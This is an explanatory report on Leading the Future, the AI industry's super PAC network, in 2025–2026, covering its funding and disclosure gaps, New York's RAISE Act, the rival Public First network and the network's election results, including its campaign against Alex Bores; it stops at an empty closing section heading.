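# The AI industry's political spending against regulation and public backlash: Leading the Future, 2025–2026

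## What Leading the Future is and what it wants

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that investors and executives in the AI industry launched in August 2025. It spends to elect politicians of both parties who favour the industry, and to defeat some of those who want to regulate it. Its leaders want Congress to pass one set of national AI rules that would override the laws states have begun to pass. The network is best known for its campaign against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026.

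### From donation to attack ad

The network's main instrument is the super PAC, a kind of committee that dates from two court rulings of 2010. In one of them, *Citizens United v. FEC*, the US Supreme Court concluded that election spending cannot corrupt a candidate who has no hand in it. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* sets out the resulting bargain: a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it may not give money to candidates or parties, or coordinate its spending with them. (The Center is a watchdog group and not a neutral one here. In May 2026 it filed a complaint about the way the network's committees report their payments.)

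Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave to Leading the Future in September 2025. The law set no limit on his gift. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may all give as much as they like, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may not give at all. Leading the Future passes money to an arm that works in one party's races, such as Think Big for the Democrats, and the arm pays for an ad. The payment is an independent expenditure if the ad urges people to vote for or against a named candidate and nobody arranged it with a campaign.

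The FEC's *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024) explains that the agency decides whether an ad was coordinated with a candidate by looking at who paid for it, what it contains and how it came about. An ad fails the last part of this test if the candidate requested it, or if a contractor working for both the campaign and the ad's sponsor passed on the campaign's plans. The Campaign Legal Center writes, however, that the FEC has never fined a super PAC for coordinating with a candidate.

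The ad must say who paid for it, in this example Think Big. According to the government-relations firm MultiState, the committee must also report to the FEC within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 on a race, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the vote. Donors appear in separate, periodic reports. These records are public, but few viewers who want to know who is behind an attack will go from the ad to Think Big, from Think Big's filings to Leading the Future, and from there to Brockman.

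A 501(c)(4) group, a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, may take unlimited donations without publishing who gave them. It can run issue ads without limit. It can also campaign in elections as long as that is not its primary purpose, which lawyers often take to mean that campaigning must make up less than half of its spending. It may also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit and not the original donor. Critics call political money from undisclosed donors "dark money".

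### Founders and arms

The launch followed talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces the press release announcing more than $100 million in commitments. The named supporters were Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale (a co-founder of the data company Palantir), and the AI search company Perplexity. The group planned to begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

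Two political consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm with many Republican clients. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York.

The Brockmans gave their own money to the super PAC, and its donor list names them. Press accounts often blur the distinction between OpenAI and its president. Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future*, for instance, says OpenAI itself leads the committee. The distinction matters legally and for anyone adding up what companies spend on politics. OpenAI is still not far removed from the network, though. Lehane took part in the founding talks as an OpenAI executive and advised Brockman on political giving, which Brockman has described as a service to OpenAI's mission.

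Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker maintained by the tech critic Molly White, describes Leading the Future as the lead committee, which raises most of the money and funds two arms, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centers, and began running ads only in mid-October 2026. Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4) group. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) introduced it in October 2025 as a group that would run issue ads for federal rather than state regulation. The launch release had given the nonprofit side wider duties, including scorecards of legislators' votes and "rapid response campaigns" against what the founders regard as misinformation.

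### The Fairshake method

The founders modeled Leading the Future on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, Vlasto was its spokesman, and Lehane had helped launch it.

Fairshake starts by raising a fund so large that candidates hear of it before it spends anything. *Silicon Valley Seeds Pro-AI Super PACs With More Than $100 Million* puts its 2024 effort at more than $130 million, which politicians cannot ignore as they can most critics in an industry. The network then spends heavily against a few opponents. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, in 2024 it put $10 million into defeating Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic.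 It also runs ads supporting friendly politicians in both parties, so that the industry has allies whoever wins.

The ads are seldom about the industry. According to a 2024 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, reposted by Coinlive, the television ads against Porter attacked her character and falsely implied that she had recently taken money from drug and oil companies. They did not mention cryptocurrency or hint that the sponsors cared about it. Porter finished third. People familiar with Fairshake told Duhigg that its supporters had no great interest in Porter herself.

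The attacks are meant to influence other politicians. In WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, White says of the AI committees that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but a defeat can serve as a threat to every other candidate. If that is right, wins and losses in the targeted races are a poor measure of success, because the main effect would be on bills that nobody introduces, which are hard to observe. An attack frightens others only if the target loses and people attribute the loss to the money.

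### One framework or a patchwork

The network wants preemption, which means a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The industry had already tried for this in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the moratorium. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties, and Leading the Future appeared later that summer.

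Moffatt and Vlasto said at the launch that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation". The network has kept using the word "patchwork" in its material since then, including in an early ad against Bores. Vlasto called instead for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called for "a uniform national approach" in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

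The industry has a reasonable argument against separate state AI rules. A developer offers much the same model in every state, so fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reports would cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry also says the resulting delay would give China an advantage.

Opponents mostly do not dispute that a good national law would be better than fifty state ones. They object to Congress overriding state laws without putting an equal standard in their place, because people would lose protections they already have if the national law were weaker or never passed. The 2025 moratorium would have overridden state laws without an equal replacement. Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI and favours more regulation, said it was funding a group that opposes freezing state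 laws "without adequate federal safeguards".

Much therefore depends on what the promised framework would contain, but the network's slogans give few details. Congress was not providing them either. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR in the summer of 2026 that little energy was going into writing federal standards before the midterms.

### What the RAISE Act requires

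New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the state law at the centre of the fight. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that she signed the original text. The rewrite became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

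Both versions concern "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The table compares the June 2025 bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the rewrite, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Passed June 2025 | Agreed December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
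| Harm the law addresses | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
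| In force | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Under the rewrite, a large developer must publish and follow a detailed framework for how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, brings in outside assessors and protects its models from theft. It can be fined if it doesn't follow the framework. It must also publish a summary of the risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It files a statement of its ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the office's costs. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the section on the attorney general's fines mentions only large developers. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

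The largest change is the removal of the June bill's ban on releasing models that were too dangerous, which the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce. The remaining duties are mainly for developers to disclose information and keep their own promises. The revenue test also exempts developers with a lot of investment but few sales from the heavier duties.

*Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025) reported that Hochul had opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's weaker law, SB 53. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) and the new office. The sponsors said that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions to kill or weaken the bill. Hochul gave a different reason for the changes, though both explanations may be true. Her message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*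 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), said the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The rewrite also makes New York a weaker example of the patchwork. Its thresholds for large developers now match California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company that complies in one has done most of the work of complying in the other. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration had opened for large developers.

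### The other committees

Leading the Future soon had an opponent with a similar structure. In 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The network has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, and an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, and later said that the money could not pay for election ads. The contest is therefore partly between rival AI companies and their backers, not only between the industry and its critics.

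Meta funds its own super PACs, separate from Leading the Future, to influence AI policy in the states, notably Texas and California. The Californian one is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Because the company itself pays, the corporate interest is plainer than in Brockman's case.

Critics think the industry is spending this money to protect itself from a populist backlash it expects, in which broad public anger over jobs, data centers, children or safety turns into votes and laws. Moffatt and Vlasto came close to saying so when they described "a vast force out there" and offered their network as the "counterforce". But they may have meant a few safety advocates and state legislators, and the industry wanted preemption before the network existed. Is the money a defence against a public backlash, and has it worked?

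## What disclosure records show about campaign money and lobbying

In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. Reports to the FEC account for a little over half of that. The rest is pledges, money in a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, or both.

### Announced and reported money

A super PAC's periodic reports list its large donors, its transfers to other committees and the companies it pays, but they can come out months after the transactions. Leading the Future registered on August 15, 2025, and filed its first report on January 30, 2026, so for five months nobody outside the network could check the $100 million figure in its launch release.

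That first filing, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists the date of every gift. On August 22, days before the launch, Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million and Perplexity gave $100,000. The Brockmans gave $25 million on September 12. The only other money received that year was bank interest.

In January, the network announced a new total of $125 million, which NOTUS, a Washington news site, compared with the filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported the April figure. The table compares these announcements with what donors had paid to the network's federal committees.

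| | Announced | Paid by donors, according to FEC filings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million | $25.1 million at launch |
| January 2026 | $125 million | $50.9 million by the end of December |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.9 million by the end of March |

Four people supplied about 99% of the $75.9 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The rest came from Ron Conway, who gave $500,000 to Think Big; a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, which gave $250,000 to American Mission; and Perplexity, which gave $100,000.

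Two published totals are higher because they count some money twice. Citation Needed's tracker lists $80.8 million, including $5.5 million for Think Big. Of that $5.5 million, $5 million came from Leading the Future, whose receipts the tracker already counts. The tracker leaves out an identical transfer to American Mission. Without the Think Big transfer, the total is $75.9 million, close to the $75.8 million shown on an earlier version of the page.

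The other inflated figure is in the FEC complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), which says a handful of investors spent over $125 million on the network. The gifts it lists add up to $125.1 million, but it counts Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million twice, once under their own names and once under their firm's. The filings record only one set of payments, which the firm's management company sent and the committee attributed to the two partners. Andreessen Horowitz's involvement is therefore more direct than OpenAI's, since the Brockmans gave in their own names.

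That leaves about $64 million of the April announcement unexplained. Some of it was probably pledges. The launch release referred to "commitments", and Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million arrived only after the network had announced $125 million. Donors can withdraw pledges, as Brockman did when he cancelled a second gift.

Some of the money may instead have gone to the nonprofit Build American AI, because the announcements covered affiliated groups and FEC reports do not show gifts to the nonprofit. The cash figures give this some support. In January the network announced $70 million in cash, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the filings of the super PAC and its affiliates. Unpaid pledges would not count as cash, so either groups outside the FEC's records held about $20 million or the network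 was using the word "cash" loosely.

In the autumn of 2025, half of the network's publicized $100 million had not reached the super PAC. This may have mattered little to the network's purpose, because a legislator deciding then whether to sponsor an AI bill had heard the $100 million figure and could not have known about the shortfall.

### What the two networks spent

Spending on candidates becomes public much faster than donations do. According to Citation Needed, the Leading the Future network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. The table compares this with the Public First network's spending. The amounts for Public First run to December 1 and come from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), two pages of a tracker by Transformer, a publication on AI politics. The number of Public First races comes from Citation Needed's *Public First*.

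| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $17.9 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $1.4 million |
| Total | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Races | 50 | 14 |

Leading the Future's network spent $18.8 million in each party's races, but all its attack money went against one Democrat, Bores. In the other 49 races it only supported candidates, spending an average of about $600,000 per race. The Public First network put an even larger share of its money into Bores's race, $15 million of $26.4 million.

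*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, put the two networks' primary spending at $50.7 million, about four-fifths of their combined total.

Independent expenditure totals leave out several other costs. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists $23.1 million in total spending by October 14, compared with $18.8 million in independent expenditures by December. Much of the difference probably went to things like polling, research and consultants. The independent expenditure totals also leave out spending on state elections. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March lists $3 million for American Mission Florida, a state committee that backed the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

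The network's total also understates what Andreessen Horowitz, its largest backer, spends on candidates friendly to the tech industry, because the firm funds Fairshake as well. White had found 15 races with both crypto and AI money when she launched her expanded tracker before the June primaries, according to *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. In seven of them, American Mission and Fairshake's Republican arm had both spent money supporting the same candidate. White thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence because the two networks share strategists. Coordination between them would be legal, since super PACs are barred from coordinating with candidates and parties but not with other super PACs.

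Leading the Future probably finished the campaign with a good deal of money left, which a super PAC can keep for the next election. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the lead committee held $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its two main arms that quarter. Transformer's figures imply that the lead committee sent Think Big another $4.5 million by mid-October. If it also paid for the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent, about $24 million remained, less running costs and any other transfers. Citation Needed lists the remaining cash as zero, but that conflicts with the filings.

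### Who paid for Public First

The Public First network's three super PACs had only $1.8 million in total on September 30. Most of the network's money sits in its nonprofit, Public First Action, which Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) covered in June. Leading the Future announced $140 million, compared with Public First Action's $80 million. It also led in money that reached federal super PACs from outside donors or the nonprofit, with $76 million to about $30 million.

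Anthropic's $20 million is the only large gift to Public First Action that a donor has made public. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing more by June 30. Sledge cites a July 22 Reuters story about a $20 million donation by Anthropic, which may be a second gift. Anthropic required that its money not be used for elections.

By the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $24 million to the super PACs, roughly four-fifths of their receipts. If it kept to Anthropic's restriction on using its gift for elections, that money came from other donors, whom the public cannot identify. When the sum was still $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic for a group demanding transparency from AI companies to hide its own donors. The criticism is fair, and it is stronger at $24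 million. The restriction may also have had little practical effect, because a nonprofit that can pay for its staff and issue ads with one donor's money has more of its other donors' money left for elections.

Some of the network's donors gave openly. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gifts of $250,000 or more from four other people at the company. Anthropic's staff gave the lead super PAC about $3.2 million in all. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000, so the two networks' donors do not always divide by company.

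Leading the Future's super PACs are the more open of the two in one respect, because almost all of their money came from donors named in disclosure records.

### Build American AI and the Delaware companies

FEC filings do not show who paid for most of the work of Leading the Future's own nonprofit, Build American AI. The lead committee's 2025 report lists the group once, as the recipient of a $500,000 donation in October. Newsio had reported a $10 million campaign for which the group's head, Nathan Leamer, was a spokesman, and the Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites a Wired report that the group was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Other donors must have paid for most of this.

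The complaint, which Campaign Legal Center filed on May 5, 2026, against Think Big and American Mission, concerns where the two super PACs' money went. Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about 94% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the super PACs' network.

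The complaint covers a little over $10.5 million in payments. The final total is probably more than $30 million, because the two arms went on to make about $35 million in independent expenditures and do not seem to have changed their method. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) still listed Summit Ridge as the payee in June, and Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) still listed Lantern in August.

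Whether this is illegal depends on how independent the companies are. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee that hires a media company does not have to report whom that company pays. The opinion was based on a company that was separate from the committee, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, and that the super PACs should therefore have named the firms that made the ads and ran the polls.

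The FEC has acted on similar facts before, in a case involving Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana. Jenkins paid for phone calls through his media company so that his reports would not name the real supplier, a firm connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

However, the evidence against the two arms is circumstantial. The complaint concedes that public records do not show whether the companies have officers or employees of their own. A recent precedent also favors the two arms. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee, partly because they thought the duty to report applied only if the first company was a mere conduit. The Center challenged that dismissal in court.

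The network is not known to have responded publicly to the allegations, and the FEC has not announced a decision. The commission keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about the merits of the allegations.

The missing names also make illegal coordination harder to detect. Nobody can check whether a campaign and a super PAC shared a contractor if the filings list only Lantern and Summit Ridge.

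### Lobbying

Companies that employ lobbyists must file separate quarterly reports estimating what they spent on lobbying Congress and federal agencies, and listing the subjects and bills they raised. Each report gives one total for all subjects. The reports do not show which side a company took, so OpenAI and Anthropic could list the same preemption bill while asking for opposite things. They also exclude state lobbying, such as the fight over the RAISE Act, and advertising aimed at the public.

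AI companies' lobbying was growing fast before Leading the Future existed. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, nearly a sevenfold increase. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which has lobbied on many other subjects for years, went from $19.3 million to $24.4 million. Its increase was only about a quarter, but in dollars it was almost three times OpenAI's total lobbying spending for 2024.

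These increases are weak evidence that the companies feared the public. OpenAI had barely begun to lobby in 2023, and its spending was so low that opening almost any serious Washington office would have multiplied it. The companies were also growing quickly and dealing with the government more on ordinary matters, including federal contracts, chip export rules, and power for data centers. They would have hired lobbyists for these even if they had no worries about voters.

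The super PAC gifts are harder to explain as a by-product of growth. The Brockmans gave $25 million, about 14 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024, to a committee that exists to influence elections.

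## What happened in the elections where the network spent

Most of Leading the Future's candidates won their primaries, but the network then lost most of its closest races in the general election. Its most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, who lost, though it is hard to show that the network caused his defeat.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers midtown and upper Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future named Bores a target in late 2025 because of his work on the RAISE Act.

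Some of the network's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which had contracts with the immigration authorities. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) said he had left the company during Trump's first term over what he said were concerns about that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, donated to the network, but his money went to American Mission, not to Think Big, which paid for the ads. As in Fairshake's campaigns, the network chose a subject that would hurt the candidate with his own party's voters, regardless of its donors' views on that subject.

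Think Big had spent $1.95 million on attack ads by March, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. That spending reached $7.6 million shortly before the vote and $8.2 million by the end.

Bores's supporters started later and spent more. The Public First network had put in about $600,000 by March but later spent $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more. A super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, who is also an Assembly member. Neither AI network backed Lasher. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts total outside spending at more than $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

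On June 23, 2026, Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

Published figures for the money behind Bores range from $13 million to $19 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, published just after the vote, gives the lowest figure and counts only the Public First network. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), a tracker using FEC filings up to November 11, gives $15 million for the same network. The extra $2 million was probably spending from the final days that was not yet in the totals when NOTUS published. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) gives the highest figure, which covers all the super PACs on the AI safety side. Larsen's pledge and Public First's $15 million add up to almost the same amount.

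### Did the attack beat him?

The margin was four points, small enough that $8.2 million in attack ads could have decided the race. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But almost twice as much AI money was spent for Bores as against him, and prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead in March.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group for AI safety laws, argues that the attack helped Bores. He told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

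The polls partly support this. In March a Public First poll put Bores first with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. A Leading the Future poll had Bores at 11%, with Schlossberg leading and Lasher at 6%. A poll for George Conway, another candidate, also had Bores at 11%. All three sponsors had a stake in the race, so their polls may be skewed, but any of these figures would mean that Bores's support rose a lot by June. However, little-known candidates often gain as undecided voters make up their minds, and Bores had many millions of dollars in ads supporting him.

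Some of the money supporting Bores came in because of the attack on him. Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats". So the ads could have lost Bores votes while the campaign against him, as a whole, gained him more than it lost. The support also exposed him to criticism. Leading the Future called him the candidate Anthropic had bought, and his rivals repeated the charge in debates. Schlossberg told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

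Lasher also had advantages that had nothing to do with AI. Nadler, his former boss, endorsed him, as did Governor Hochul and Bloomberg. He campaigned on housing, the cost of living and his long record in Democratic politics. These advantages are probably the best explanation for the result, since they also account for his lead in the prediction markets before most of the AI money arrived. The other two explanations may also have contributed, but the attack, the counterattack and Bloomberg's money all came in the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

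The defeat also did little to advance the industry's position on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First had said his side would win either way.

The campaign may still have been worth the money to its donors as a warning to other politicians. Bores said in his concession speech that the donors had wanted to make an example of him. The warning did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate the same week.

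### The other primaries

In the Republican primaries, the network looked for open seats with crowded fields. The Texas Tribune reported on this approach in Texas, where retirements and redistricting had opened several seats. American Mission spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. That was nearly half of all ad spending on his behalf. The group's ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Gober won his nomination, and so did Jessica Steinmann, who received about $511,000 in support. Jace Yarbrough, who received almost $130,000, became the nominee when his runoff opponent withdrew.

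In North Carolina's 1st district, Laurie Buckhout won a crowded Republican primary with about $509,000 from the network. By April the industry's groups had won nearly all the races they had entered, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026).

The network had less success in Illinois. Think Big spent about $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won her Democratic primary, and $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, who lost his. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, reports that Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million attacking Jackson. FEC-based totals show no spending by Public First's network against any Democrat, so the money more likely supported one of his opponents. Brown concludes that the two industries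 "mostly lost" in Illinois, which fits crypto better than AI. The largest failure was by the crypto group Fairshake, which spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the winner of the Senate primary.

The network claimed spring victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, Fox News reported, but did not mention Jackson's defeat. Fox News quoted Zac Moffatt saying that "recent success" had allowed the network to expand into more primaries. In July, after Bores had lost, a spokesman told Axios that the network would keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Asked about Bores, Josh Vlasto claimed no credit for the result and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework.

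### The general election

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where American Mission and Building the Future spent about $5 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, including some in her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

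The table shows how Graham and three other candidates backed by the network did in close races. The amounts include primary spending, and the vote shares are from counts on November 4.

| Race | Candidate | Network's support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | About $5 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
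| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

The three losers were Republicans and the winner was a Democrat, in an election that went badly for Republicans almost everywhere. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including South Carolina's, and that NBC projected Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats. The results of these races therefore do not show on their own that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

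Opponents tried to use the money against the candidates who benefited from it. Andrews's nickname for Graham was one example. Another was an ad that attacked Buckhout for having AI super PAC support. The ad is included in the survey of campaign ads in *The AI Election* (2026) by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Guardrails Alliance, a separate group that favors stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout, more than Leading the Future had spent to get her nominated. Finding out whether any of this affected the vote would require comparing the swing against these candidates with the swing against similar Republicans who had no AI money.

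The other AI groups also backed Republicans who lost. Public First spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to Moskowitz in the Florida race, where the two networks were again on opposite sides. It did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican who lost his seat. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, a description that flatters the group, given how the Republicans it backed did.

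White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, most of it crypto money. About $64 million went to the failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio.

In October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That much-quoted figure comes to roughly $3 million, less than Leading the Future spent on Graham alone. The two amounts cover different spending, however. Some of the money spent on Graham paid for her runoff, and Building the Future started its ads so late that the calculation probably left out part of its spending. Sledge also measured against the spending of both networks, including more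 than $20 million on Bores, while spending on Graham was about 14% of Leading the Future's own total.

### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake told a newsletter that the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) grouped the races by how close they were expected to be.

| Fairshake's races | Won | Contested | Win rate |
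|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

White's totals differ slightly from the spokesman's but give nearly the same overall win rate. Fairshake won only slightly more than half of the competitive races. The 74 easy races raised its win rate to 91%, and another 74 easy races would have raised it to 95%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

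Leading the Future's record also depends on which races one counts. The network got the result it wanted in eight of nine contested primaries, if Bores's defeat counts as a success. These nine are the primaries described above and those that Graham and Flint won. It got the result it wanted in one of the four close general elections. The combined figure, nine out of thirteen or 69%, describes neither group well. These thirteen races are not the network's full record, and they probably overrepresent successes that it advertised.

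The share of money that backed winners depends on which groups are counted. Think Big and American Mission spent $6.8 million on general election races with a declared winner, and 69% of it backed the winner, according to the tracker PaidForPolitics. The tracker does not include Building the Future, which spent almost all its money on Graham. Including that spending lowers the share to about half.

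Half is slightly above the average in PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which finds that 44% of all outside money in the general election backed winners. But the averages mostly reflect which party a group supported. All of the $281.5 million spent by the Democratic group WinSenate backed winners, compared with only 3% of the $345.1 million spent by SLF, which supports Republican Senate candidates. That gap is not evidence that Republican consultants had become worse at making ads.

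Some of Leading the Future's victories may also have gained it little. Think Big endorsed Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed new rules for AI used in housing, employment and credit. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were funding candidates who already agreed with them. If such a candidate would have won anyway, the money has not changed a vote in Congress, though it may have bought some goodwill.

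### What ads can do

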